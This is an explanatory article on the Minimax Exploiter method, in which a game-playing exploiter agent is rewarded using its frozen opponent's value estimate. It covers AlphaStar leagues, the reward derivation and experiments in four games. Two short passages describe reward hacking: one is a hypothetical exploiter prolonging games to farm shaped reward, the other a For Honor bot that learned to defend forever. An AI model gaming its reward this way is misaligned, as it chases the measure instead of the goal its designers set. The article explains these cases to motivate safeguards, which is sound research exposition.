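# Minimax exploiter agents: training an adversary on its opponent's value estimate

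## What is an exploiter agent, and why train one?

An exploiter agent is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular opponent. It learns by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Developers use exploiters to improve a main agent, which should play well against everybody. The exploiter searches for any strategy that beats the main agent, and the main agent then practises against it until that strategy stops working. The best-known system built this way is DeepMind's AlphaStar, presented in 2019, which reached the top league of human players in the strategy video game StarCraft II.

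Exploiters take a long time to train. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024), a paper from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, proposes speeding up training by rewarding the exploiter for reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad for itself. Understanding why this might work requires a few concepts from game theory and reinforcement learning.

### Games, returns and values

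In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' rewards always add up to zero. Chess is an example if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. One-on-one StarCraft is another. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation.

An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards from now to the end of the game. Usually the sum discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that

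G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V of a position is the average return a player can expect from there. The Q-function gives the expected return for taking a given action in that position and following the policy afterwards. A learning agent doesn't know the true values, so it predicts them with a neural network. Such a prediction is called a value estimate.

The value of a position depends on how both sides play. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a player has two options. Action A ends the game at once, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, so its Q-value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Action B leads to a certain win two steps later, so its Q-value is 0.9² = 0.81. If the player picks each action half the time, the position is worth about 0.5 to that player and, because the game is zero-sum, about −0.5 to the opponent. If the opponent then learns a defence that turns half of B's wins into losses,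 B's Q-value falls to 0 and A becomes the better move, even though the position is the same.

### Freezing one player

That dependence causes trouble when both players learn at once. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of consequences, and an opponent that keeps changing breaks this assumption. The remedy is to freeze the opponent so that it stops learning. *TLeague* (Sun, Xiong et al., 2020) explains that a frozen opponent's policy becomes part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. The learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, to which any standard algorithm can be applied.

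In game theory, the solution to that problem is called the best response, the policy that does as well as possible against the given opponent. Suppose a frozen player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average score of +0.25. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response. An opponent who noticed this policy could beat it every time by playing scissors, but an exploiter only has to do well against the frozen player.

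Exploitability measures how much a best response wins. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of a policy π as

v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the result that perfect play guarantees, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against it. Exploitability is this shortfall averaged over the two seats. In rock-paper-scissors v* is 0, so the rock-lover has an exploitability of 0.25, while a player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Zero means that the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its play alone.

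Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because finding an exact best response requires searching the entire tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. They instead train an exploiter and measure how much it wins. This works well on small games, where the result can be checked against the exact answer. Against a trained agent in Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, the exploiter found 93% of the true exploitability. Against a player who always calls in a much larger poker game, it found only 69%. A trained exploiter therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, so a win shows a real weakness but a failure doesn't rule one out.

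Ordinary matches can hide how exploitable an agent is. The Leduc agent lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-optimal opponent, which plays safely rather than trying to exploit its rival's mistakes. The exploiter won about 2.2 chips per game from the same agent, averaged over the two seats. Timbers and colleagues also note that exploitability alone is a crude measure of strength, since a strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same score as a program that always resigns. The two differ in how much training an exploiter needs to beat them.

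### What self-play misses

The simplest way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which it plays against its own current version, so its opponent is always at the right level. But in many games, strategies cannot be ranked from worst to best, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In rock-paper-scissors, a self-play learner that favours rock will move to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's own account of the project, uses the term "forgetting" for this pattern, in which each new version beats the last one but loses the ability to beat an older one.

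One remedy is fictitious self-play, which dates from the 1950s. The learner plays against a mixture of all its past versions, and in two-player zero-sum games the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared training schemes for AlphaStar by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions. Pure self-play scored 46%, and the schemes that included past versions scored about 70%. In the usual ratings from test matches, pure self-play came close to the best of these schemes, so the forgetting showed up only in games against past versions.

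A second weakness is that the agent may never have visited certain positions, and past versions don't help because they may not have visited them either. An agent learns from the games it plays, and it steers those games towards what it already does well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft and using them clumsily makes its results worse, so the agent and all its copies stop building them before discovering that skilled use of aircraft wins. If an opponent then attacks with a competent air force, the agent faces unfamiliar positions where its policy and value estimates are guesses.

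Playing more games helps self-play cover more positions, up to a point. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, attributes the stable self-play of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero partly to the large number of games and partly to a look-ahead search that adds variety to the positions. Good coverage is harder to get in long video games. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* that much of the difficulty lies in reaching the strategically important positions at all, so they start some training games in the middle, from positions recorded in earlier play. An exploiter addresses the same problem because, as the main agent's opponent, it has a reason to steer the main agent into unfamiliar positions, where the exploiter is more likely to win.

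### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar combined these ideas in a league, a growing pool of frozen players that the learning agents both play against and add to. The league had three kinds of learning agent.

The main agents, one for each of StarCraft's three races, had to beat every opponent. They played 35% of their games in self-play, 50% against past players of every kind, and 15% against past main exploiters and past main agents they could no longer beat. Their training never restarted from scratch.

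The main exploiters, also one per race, trained against the current main agents. Once a main exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the learner to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human players. The reset pushes the next attempt towards a different weakness. Bairamian and colleagues set out to speed up the training of this kind of exploiter, though theirs faces a frozen copy of the main agent, whereas AlphaStar's faced one that was still learning.

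The league exploiters, two per race, played against the whole pool and looked for strategies that no player in it could handle.

The league chose among past players based on the learner's win rate against each one. If that win rate is x, the chance of drawing the opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p = 2 and the main agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the main agent plays about 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and 1% against the easiest. With uniform sampling, it could ignore a rare strategy that beats it, because one bad matchup among hundreds barely changes its average win rate. Struggling learners, and main exploiters that were winning less than 20% of their games, could use the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near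 their own level.

The exploiters turned out to be specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each agent had a win rate of at least 70% against the next. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone.

Pools of this kind are still used. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a rated league, frozen past versions of itself and deliberately flawed hand-written players.

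### Why exploiters are expensive

AlphaStar's learners got their main reward at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. This reward measures exactly what the developers want, but it is sparse and gives the agent little information. According to DeepMind, the agent must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won.

Bairamian and colleagues illustrate the problem with Tic-Tac-Toe. A player who makes a losing first move finds out only when the game ends, and the result must then be used to correct the estimate for that move. The simplest form of Q-learning does this one step at a time. The first loss changes only the estimate for the last move. When a later game passes through the same position, the estimate for the move before it changes, and so on back to the opening. Tic-Tac-Toe games are short, but in a long game this process is slow. Even with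 methods that spread the final result over many steps at once, a single loss doesn't show which of several thousand actions caused it.

Learning is especially hard for a new exploiter because its opponent is already good. If the exploiter loses nearly every game, it almost always receives the same reward of −1, which provides little information about which of its actions were better. AlphaStar reduced this problem by first training exploiters to imitate human play and by giving them easier opponents when they were losing.

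The problem grows as training succeeds, because each generation of exploiters meets a stronger main agent. Vinyals and colleagues report that their main exploiters performed worse over time, and they take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, a StarCraft II project at Tencent, read the same results as a sign that the computing spent on those exploiters should have gone elsewhere. Both readings can be true. When the Tencent team tried to copy the AlphaStar league on far less hardware, they would have needed more than ten days per attempt to give an exploiter as many training steps as AlphaStar did in about one day. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. This was partly because Tencent's imitation-trained network, from which the exploiters started,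 played worse than DeepMind's. The team responded by letting some exploiters continue from earlier ones instead of resetting.

Bairamian and colleagues cite the amount of computing both projects used to motivate their method, but some of the details are wrong. They attribute the smaller project to TLeague, which is the training software. The run they describe is TStarBot-X, a separate study to which Sun and colleagues refer readers for the StarCraft results. They also overstate AlphaStar's processor count tenfold and describe its TPU cores (Google's machine-learning hardware) as GPUs.

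| | AlphaStar as quoted by Bairamian and colleagues | AlphaStar, corrected | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | 139 million | 139 million | 20 million |
| Training time | 44 days | 44 days | 57 days |
| CPU cores | about 500,000 | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Accelerators | about 3,000 GPUs | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 GPUs |

The corrected AlphaStar figures come from Han and colleagues and match the hardware that Vinyals and colleagues describe: twelve learners, each with 256 TPU cores and the equivalent of 150 processors of 28 cores. The two systems' results are less "comparable" than Bairamian and colleagues say. AlphaStar played all three races on four maps and earned an official ranking. TStarBot-X played one race, against opponents of the same race, on one map, and lost one of the few dozen test games it played against invited experts.

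Exploiters are still expensive to train. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve learners were exploiters, each with the same hardware as a main agent, so three quarters of the training hardware went to producing opponents for the main agents. In TStarBot-X, exploiters used two thirds of the training GPUs. A research laboratory can afford that once, but a game studio, as Bairamian and colleagues point out, may change its game's rules every day during development. An agent that needs six weeks of training is then out of date before it is finished.

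## How does the main agent's value estimate become the exploiter's reward?

The minimax reward adapts minimax search, one of the oldest ways to make a computer play a board game. The program tries every move in the current position, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play reaches the end of the game. It then works backwards from the results, keeping the best result for itself at its own turns and the worst at the opponent's turns, because a good opponent would choose the move that leads to it. This gives each move in the current position a value that assumes perfect play by both sides afterwards.

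Tic-Tac-Toe has fewer than 3⁹ (19,683) board positions, so a computer can finish this search in moments. The same search isn't feasible in chess, where a player has 30 to 40 legal moves per turn on average, according to Ubisoft's blog post on the minimax exploiter. At 35 moves per turn, there are about 52 million ways to play the next five turns.

In a league, the main agent's value estimate can replace the search. The developer owns both agents, so the training program has white-box access to the main agent, meaning it can read the network's outputs as well as the agent's moves. Ubisoft gives a chess example in which the game is level until the exploiter makes a mistake that will lose the game five moves later. A strong opponent's value estimate rises immediately after the mistake, so the training program can penalise the exploiter then instead of waiting for the result.

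### The zero-sum identity

The main agent's value estimate measures how good a position is for the main agent. In a zero-sum game, it can also be used to measure how good the exploiter's move was. Let s be a position where the exploiter moves, a the move it chooses, r(s, a) the reward the game gives it for that move, and s′ the position the main agent then faces.

The exploiter's return is the reward for this move plus the discounted return from the next position on, marked here with a dash:

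G_exploiter = r(s, a) + γG′_exploiter

The two players' rewards cancel out at every move, as in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020), so the main agent loses whatever the exploiter earns from s′ onwards, and G′_exploiter = −G′_main. Substituting this and averaging over all the ways the game can continue gives

Q_exploiter(s, a) = r(s, a) − γV_main(s′).

A move's value is its immediate reward minus the discounted value of the position it leaves to the opponent. If dice or other chance events affect s′, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible next positions.

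Suppose the main agent is the player from the earlier example with actions A and B, whose position is worth about 0.5 to it at γ = 0.9. If the exploiter makes a move that leads to that position and gives no immediate reward, the move is worth about 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45 to the exploiter.

The same relation can train a game-playing program on its own. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write it for two perfect players as

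V*(s) = max [R(s, a) − γV*(s′)],

where the maximum runs over the available moves and every value is from the viewpoint of the player to move. Their program starts with a rough value estimate and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. If the program could do this for every position, it would have exact values after at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves, because each round carries the final results back by one move. In larger games a neural network has to approximate the process. On Connect Four and a small version of the board game Hex, the network learned more accurate values than the team's own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that combines learning with search.

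During training, the main agent has already learned from the results of many games how valuable earlier states are. An exploiter that uses the main agent's value estimate doesn't have to repeat all of that learning.

Bairamian and colleagues omit γ when they derive the identity, so their version is correct only for γ = 1. Their reward formula includes γ, so the omission doesn't affect the method. With their γ of 0.995, it would change the value of a single step by only half a percent.

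A more serious problem is that the identity requires the main agent's true average return against this particular exploiter. The main agent learned its estimate against other opponents, and once frozen it cannot adjust to a new one. Bairamian and colleagues accept that the estimate will almost never be accurate in practice, so they mix it with the game's own reward.

### The minimax reward

The formula for the mixture is

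r_minimax(s, a) = r(s, a) − αγ(1 − d) · max Q_main(s′, ·).

- r(s, a) is the game's own reward to the exploiter, for example +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for any other move.
- Q_main(s′, ·) is the list of the main agent's Q-values in the next position, one for each action it could take, and "max" picks the largest.
- γ is the discount factor, which applies because s′ comes one step later.
- d is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − d) removes the estimate at the end of the game, when the real result is known.
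- α is the proxy weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the main agent's estimate counts. With α = 0, the exploiter gets only the game's own reward.

The identity contains V_main(s′), whereas the formula has the maximum of Q_main. The two are equal if the main agent plays greedily, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. A position's value is the average of its actions' Q-values, weighted by how often the player chooses each action. A greedy player gives all the weight to the best action, so the average equals the maximum. In the example, action A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.81. The player's value is about 0.5 if it picks A and B equally often, but 0.81 if it always picks B. If it picks at random 1% of the time and otherwise plays B, its value is about 0.807, so an occasional random move makes little difference.

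The exploiter collects the most reward by choosing moves that leave the main agent's best option as poor as possible. It minimises the opponent's maximum, hence the name. The method evaluates only positions that come up in play, whereas a minimax search also examines moves that the exploiter could have played but didn't. This lets it work in video games with too many possible continuations to list.

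In the identity, −γV_main(s′) stands for the whole of the rest of the game, whereas the minimax reward adds a fraction of it on top of the rest of the game, which the exploiter's own Q-function still has to predict. If the main agent's estimate predicts a win at ten successive moves, the exploiter receives ten small penalties before it loses. Bairamian and colleagues also trained a comparison agent that applies the identity directly. It uses α = 1 and ignores everything after the immediate reward, so its Q-function learns the main agent's evaluation with the sign reversed.

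Because of the added rewards, the policy that maximizes the minimax reward may not be the one that wins the most games. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the two are the same, but they accept the risk because only the exploiters learn from the modified reward. The main agent still learns from the game's own reward.

Reward shaping is an old technique that adds rewards to speed up learning. A chess programmer might give the agent a reward of 1 for capturing a pawn and 3 for capturing a knight. As Ubisoft points out, the programmer then has to decide what each piece is worth and whether counting pieces is a good way to learn chess. Useful intermediate rewards are even harder to think of for Tic-Tac-Toe or Connect 4. The minimax reward turns a sparse reward into a dense one without such decisions, although any errors in the main agent's estimate carry over into it.

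### A Tic-Tac-Toe example

The squares of the board are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. X, the main agent, opens in corner 1. O, the exploiter, replies on the neighbouring edge, square 2. This reply lets X force a win. X takes the centre, square 5, and threatens to complete the diagonal at 9, so O has to block there. X then takes 7, which threatens to complete one line at 3 and another at 4. O can block only one of them, and X wins at the other.

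In the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment of Bairamian and colleagues, a complete minimax search plays the opponent's part and provides its evaluation. After O's reply on the edge, the search gives X a value of +1. The reply itself pays nothing and the game goes on, so r = 0 and d = 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.995, and before any shift, O receives

0 − 0.1 × 0.995 × (1 − 0) × 1 = −0.0995.

A learned Q-function would give X a value slightly below 1, because it discounts a win that is still a few moves away, but the penalty would again be close to −0.1.

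If O replies in the centre instead, perfect play leads to a draw, so X's value and O's reward are both 0. The centre is the only one of O's eight possible replies that avoids a loss.

| O's reply to the corner opening | Result with perfect play | Value to X | O's immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Draw | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the other seven squares | X wins | 1 | −0.0995 |

With the game's own reward, O receives 0 for each of its first two moves in the losing game and −1 for its third, because X's answer ends the game. One-step Q-learning propagates a loss back by one move per game, so it needs at least three games through the same positions to lower the estimate for O's reply on the edge. With the minimax reward, the first game lowers that estimate. The change is small, since the penalty is a tenth of the size of a loss, and the rest still has to propagate back from the end of the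 game. But it is enough to put the estimate for the edge below the estimate for the centre.

The penalties also add up. Without discounting, O receives about −0.1 for each of its first two moves and −1 for the third, so its total reward for the lost game is about −1.2 instead of −1.

### The downward shift

When the main agent predicts a loss, its value estimate is negative, and subtracting it gives the exploiter a positive reward. In a long game, the exploiter could therefore collect more reward by staying ahead than by winning. Suppose it can keep returning to positions that the main agent values at −0.8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.995, each step adds a reward of 0.1 × 0.995 × 0.8 ≈ 0.08. If the exploiter never finishes the game, its discounted total approaches 0.08 / (1 − 0.995) = 16, whereas the reward for a win is 1. Prolonging the game this way would be reward hacking, which means collecting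 reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

To prevent it, Bairamian and colleagues shift the added reward downwards so that it can never be positive. The size of the shift is |R_min|, the absolute value of the smallest reward in the game. In a game that pays only at the end, a player can't expect less than R_min, so V_main(s′) ≥ R_min. It follows that

−V_main(s′) − |R_min| ≤ −R_min − |R_min|,

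and the right-hand side is 0 when R_min is negative, as it is in any game where losing costs something. If a loss pays −1, a position that the main agent values at −0.8 now contributes −0.2 (before the weighting by α) instead of +0.8. A level position contributes −1, and one that the main agent is sure to win contributes −2. Circling in good positions no longer earns anything. Almost every extra move now has a cost, which brings side effects of its own.

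The paper doesn't specify whether α multiplies the shift as well. The inequality suggests that it does, in which case the reward becomes

r(s, a) − αγ(1 − d) · [max Q_main(s′, ·) + |R_min|].

O then earns −0.0995 for replying in the centre and −0.199 for replying on the edge. If the shift stayed outside the weighting, the rewards would be −1 and about −1.1, and an ordinary move would bring as large a penalty as losing the game. The difference between the two rewards is the same either way.

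The bound is approximate, because a neural network can predict a value below the true minimum. It fails altogether in games with many small rewards. If a boxer loses a point for every punch it takes, a single reward is never below −1, but the value of a position in which it expects to take five punches is close to −5. For such games, and for games whose minimum reward is unknown, Bairamian and colleagues suggest recording the lowest value estimate during the main agent's training and shifting by that amount. The exploiter may still find positions that the main agent rates even lower, but a shift that is safe in every case would be very large. With a possible reward of −1 at every step and γ = 0.995, the lowest possible value is −1 / (1 − 0.995) = −200.

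### Games without turns

In a turn-based game, s′ is the position at the main agent's next turn. The sword-fighting game For Honor has no turns because both players act in real time. Each agent makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, but the game rejects it if the agent's fighter is still in an animation, such as swinging a sword or reeling from a blow. The two agents therefore act at different moments, and one may act several times before the other can act.

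Bairamian and colleagues match the two agents' decisions in chronological order. This most naturally means that each exploiter action goes with the main agent's next decision. Suppose the exploiter acts at 0, 300 and 600 milliseconds, while the main agent is reeling and can't act until 800 milliseconds. All three actions then share the main agent's evaluation at 800 milliseconds, so they receive the same added reward even if only one of them did the damage.

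Matching by time also makes the identity less exact, because the derivation assumes that both players discount the future at the same rate. If each agent's steps are its own decisions, the exploiter can take three steps while the main agent takes one, so the two can discount the same period by different amounts.

The match also has to supply the position from the main agent's side. A For Honor agent takes 160 numbers as input. Of these, 60 describe its own fighter (health, stamina, stance and current animation), 60 describe the opponent's, 36 mark which actions are available, and four cover distance, speed and whether a parry is possible. The two agents' inputs therefore list the fighters in opposite order, so the exploiter's own health appears as the opponent's health in the main agent's input. Pairing the exploiter's action with a position recorded for the main agent avoids any reordering,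 because the numbers are already in the order that the main agent's network expects.

### The training loop

The minimax reward replaces one number in an otherwise standard learning algorithm. Bairamian and colleagues use a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a Q-value for every action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained it on seven Atari games from screen pixels. In a turn-based game, an exploiter trains as follows.

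1. Freeze a copy of the main agent. Give the exploiter a network with random weights and an empty memory.
2. Let the exploiter move in position s. It usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability (1% in these experiments) it picks at random, so that it keeps trying new moves.
3. Let the frozen main agent reply. Record the position s′ that the main agent faced, the position s″ in which the exploiter moves next, the game's reward, and whether the game has ended.
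4. If the game goes on, run the main agent's network on s′, take the largest Q-value and compute the minimax reward, including the shift if there is one. If the game has ended, keep the game's own reward.
5. Store s, the action, the reward from step 4, s″ and d in the memory.
6. Draw a random batch of stored steps. Consecutive positions in a game are very similar, and learning from them in order can make training unstable.
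7. Compute a target for each step in the batch. The target is the stored reward plus γ times the exploiter's own highest Q-value in s″, or the stored reward alone if the game ended there.
8. Adjust the exploiter's weights to bring its Q-values for the stored actions closer to these targets.
9. Return to step 2, starting a new game whenever one ends, until the exploiter wins often enough or runs out of time.

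The loop may involve a second frozen network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Feedback* (2020) describes DeepMind's 2015 version of the algorithm, which computes the targets in step 7 with a copy of the learner's network that stays fixed for a while, because targets that change after every update make learning unstable. That copy belongs to the exploiter and is unrelated to the frozen main agent. Bairamian and colleagues use a variant with a double Q-function, in which one network chooses the best next action and another estimates its value. This counteracts overestimation, which occurs because the largest of several noisy predictions is usually too high.

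Only step 4 is new, and it requires one extra evaluation of the main agent's network per recorded move. The number of available actions doesn't change this, because a deep Q-network computes all its Q-values in a single pass, as Mnih and colleagues explain.

By a rough calculation, evaluating the main agent's network once for each new step can add less than 1% to the exploiter's computation. Mnih and colleagues train on a batch of 32 stored steps after every new one. Each stored step needs one pass for the current Q-values, one for the target and a backward pass to adjust the weights, and Boige and colleagues count the backward pass as three ordinary ones. The batch therefore takes about 160 passes, and the evaluation adds one more if the two agents' networks are the same size. The estimate can be stored with the step, because a frozen network always gives the same output for the same position.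 Recomputing it every time a step was drawn from memory would add 32 passes, or 20%. A main agent that is itself a deep Q-network already computes these Q-values when it chooses its reply. Bairamian and colleagues compare their exploiters by training time on the clock instead of by number of games or updates, so the comparison includes any time their method spends on the extra evaluation.

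## Does the estimate help an exploiter learn to win sooner?

In all four games that Bairamian and colleagues tried, exploiters trained on the minimax reward learned faster than those trained only on the final result. In Atari Boxing, however, a simple reward for landing punches worked better than the minimax reward. In For Honor, the minimax exploiters had a clear lead after one day of training, but it doesn't seem to have grown after that.

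### Measuring speed in hours

One can measure learning speed in game steps, network updates or hours. Bairamian and colleagues gave all the agents in a comparison the same number of hours, so the time the minimax exploiter spends on the extra network evaluation counts against it.

The paper's subtitle calls the method "data efficient", which would mean learning more from each game played, but hours measure this only indirectly. The extra evaluation can only slow the exploiter down, so on the same hardware it should play no more game steps per hour than an ordinary exploiter. If it is ahead after the same number of hours, it is probably ahead per game step too. Hours also depend on the hardware and on how well the program is written, so other researchers can't easily compare their results with these.

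All the learners are deep Q-networks with two hidden layers. Each experiment repeats the same training run with several seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices.

| Game | Frozen opponent | Units per hidden layer | α | Training time | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Complete minimax search | 64 | 0.1 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Connect 4 | Minimax search, three moves deep | 512 | 0.01 | 12 hours | 3 or 5 |
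| Atari Boxing | Deep Q-network | 512 | 0.005 | 3 hours | 5 |
| For Honor | Current main agent of a league | 512 | 0.01 | 24 hours | 3 |

For Connect 4, the paper gives three seeds in the text and five in a caption.

### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect 4

The Tic-Tac-Toe opponent plays perfectly, so an exploiter can at best draw, which scores 0, and the experiment measures how soon an agent stops losing. The opponent's evaluation is also exact, which makes this the most favourable case for the method. Over 30 minutes, the minimax exploiter learned faster than an ordinary deep Q-network that received only the final result. Bairamian and colleagues call it "significantly more efficient", but they show the scores as curves and report neither a statistical test nor how long each agent took to reach a given score.

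In Connect 4, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four of their own. The opponent searches only three moves ahead and effectively plays at random unless one side can force a win within that range. Bairamian and colleagues chose this opponent because its evaluation is flawed, as a main agent's would be. The minimax exploiter again learned much faster than the ordinary network, but an agent trained on the evaluation alone failed to learn the game.

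The value estimate in this experiment contains very little information for most of the game, because the search finds no forced win and presumably returns 0. It becomes useful shortly before the end. If the exploiter makes a move that lets the opponent threaten two lines at once, the opponent creates the two threats, the exploiter blocks one, and the opponent completes the other. This takes three moves, so the search returns +1 immediately after the exploiter's mistake, and the exploiter receives a penalty of 0.01 × 0.995 × 1 ≈ 0.01. An ordinary learner receives −1 for its next move, the useless block, and has to propagate that loss back to the mistake in a later game. The estimate therefore gives the exploiter feedback one of its own moves earlier, but the penalty is about a hundredth the size of the real loss.

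The speedup is surprisingly large for such a weak signal, and the downward shift may explain part of it. If α multiplies the shift, the exploiter receives a penalty of about 0.01 for every move that leads to a level position, whatever the search finds. In simple forms of Q-learning, a constant penalty like this encourages exploration because it pushes the estimates for moves the agent has tried below the estimates for moves it hasn't. That could matter a great deal for an agent that picks only 1% of its moves at random. The ordinary network received no such penalty, and the study doesn't include an agent that received the penalty without the evaluation, which would have separated the two effects.

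### Atari Boxing

In both board games, the estimate comes from a search algorithm. Of the four games, Atari Boxing is the simplest in which the estimate comes from a trained network, as it would in a league. Two boxers move around a ring and score points by landing punches. Bairamian and colleagues shortened the match by lowering the winning score from 100 points to ten. Their agents read the console's memory, a more compact input than the pixels on the screen.

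They trained one deep Q-network against a player that moved at random, then trained a second against the first and froze it as the opponent. They wanted to imitate a league that has been running for several generations, when exploiters have more trouble winning. Two rounds of training imitate such a league only roughly, but the opponent's value estimate does have the relevant flaw of coming from games against a player other than the exploiter.

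Three learners trained against this opponent for three hours. One received a sparse reward of +1 for winning the match and −1 for losing it, another received +1 for every punch it landed, and the third was the minimax exploiter. The minimax exploiter learned much faster than the learner with the sparse reward, but the learner rewarded for every punch was faster than both.

Ubisoft attributes this to a peculiarity of the game, in which a boxer loses nothing by being hit, so pure aggression is a good strategy. That can't be the whole explanation, because every punch a boxer takes brings the opponent closer to ten points. A more basic reason is that boxers win by landing punches, so the dense reward measures progress towards the goal almost directly. The measure is imperfect, since a boxer who loses 10–9 collects nine rewards, nearly as many as the winner. But a beginner gets useful feedback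 from its first successful punch, whereas the main agent's estimate has to be accurate before it helps.

A developer therefore doesn't need the minimax reward when a good dense reward is obvious. Bairamian and colleagues argue that most complex games have no such obvious reward, and they test this in For Honor.

### The For Honor league

For Honor is a commercial action game in which armoured fighters meet in close combat. The experiment uses its duel mode, where two fighters face each other until one has lost all its health. Both agents always play the Warden, a knight with a long sword. An agent chooses from 36 actions:

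- six basic attacks, which are light or heavy and come from the left, the right or above
- 17 special moves that belong to the Warden
- three parries and three changes of stance, one for each direction
- four dodges
- a feint, a guard break (which opens up a blocking opponent), and doing nothing.

The fighters always face each other, and the agents control their movement only through a few actions such as dodges. This makes the task easier than the full game that people play.

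The earlier experiments used one fixed opponent, but here Bairamian and colleagues ran a league built on a simplified version of the TLeague software. It has one main agent and one exploiter, leaves out the league exploiters that AlphaStar used, and uses no recordings of human play. The main agent starts from a network that already wins at least 85% of its duels against the game's built-in scripted fighters, while the exploiter starts from random weights.

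1. The exploiter trains against a frozen copy of the main agent until it wins 85% of their duels. At that point it counts as converged.
2. The converged exploiter joins the pool of opponents. The main agent, which trains the whole time, now has to deal with it as well. The league picks the main agent's opponents in proportion to their win rates, except that 10% of the time it picks any member of the pool at random.
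3. The main agent counts as converged when it wins 85% of its duels against every member of the pool. The next exploiter then starts from new random weights against a frozen copy of the improved main agent, which keeps its own network.

An exploiter that converges early has to wait, because a new generation can't begin until the main agent has converged too.

The experiments used far less hardware than AlphaStar. One machine ran four copies of the game, each with ten duels at double speed, and the networks trained on two GPUs. Two of the four copies produced experience for the exploiter. In 24 hours, those two copies produced 2 × 10 × 2 × 24 = 960 hours of fighting in total for all of a league's exploiters.

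Bairamian and colleagues ran four versions of this league, which differed only in the exploiter's reward. Every exploiter received +10 for winning a duel and −10 for losing one, and three of the four types had an additional reward term.

| Exploiter | Extra reward | Converged exploiters in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | None | Fewer than 9 on the best seed |
| Defensive | A penalty for each hit taken | 9 on the best seed |
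| Aggressive | A bonus for each hit landed | 9 on the best seed |
| Minimax | The main agent's estimate, with α = 0.01 | 11 on every seed |

The paper reports that the defensive and aggressive exploiters both outperformed the vanilla exploiter, with nine on their best seeds. It doesn't state the vanilla exploiter's count in words, but this result implies a count of eight at most.

A win gives a reward of 10, so the main agent's value estimate can range from about −10 to 10. At α = 0.01, the estimate changes the exploiter's reward by up to 0.1 per step. This is 1% of the reward for a win, the same proportion as in Connect 4.

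The defensive and aggressive exploiters represent rewards a developer might write by hand. Such rewards can go wrong. In an interview with Ubisoft (2022), one of the company's researchers described a For Honor bot that received a bonus for defending and learned to defend forever, never ending the fight. The defensive exploiter's reward avoids this problem by using a penalty instead of a bonus. An agent that only avoids hits receives 0, while one that wins receives 10, so the agent still has a reason to finish the duel. The downward shift in the minimax reward works on the same principle.

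### What the exploiter counts measure

The minimax exploiter's lead after 24 hours is unlikely to be luck, even with only three seeds per reward type. Each of its three runs produced more converged exploiters than any of the nine runs with other rewards. If the type of reward made no difference, the minimax runs would take the top three places out of twelve in only one case in 220.

The count is an indirect measure of how fast an exploiter learns, though, because it also depends on how long the main agent takes to catch up. Suppose the main agent always takes one hour to adapt to a new exploiter. If each exploiter needs two hours of training, a generation takes three hours and the league produces eight exploiters a day. Halving the training time to one hour shortens a generation to two hours and raises the count to 12, an increase of only 50%. The difference between 11 and eight or fewer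 may therefore understate how much faster the minimax exploiter learned.

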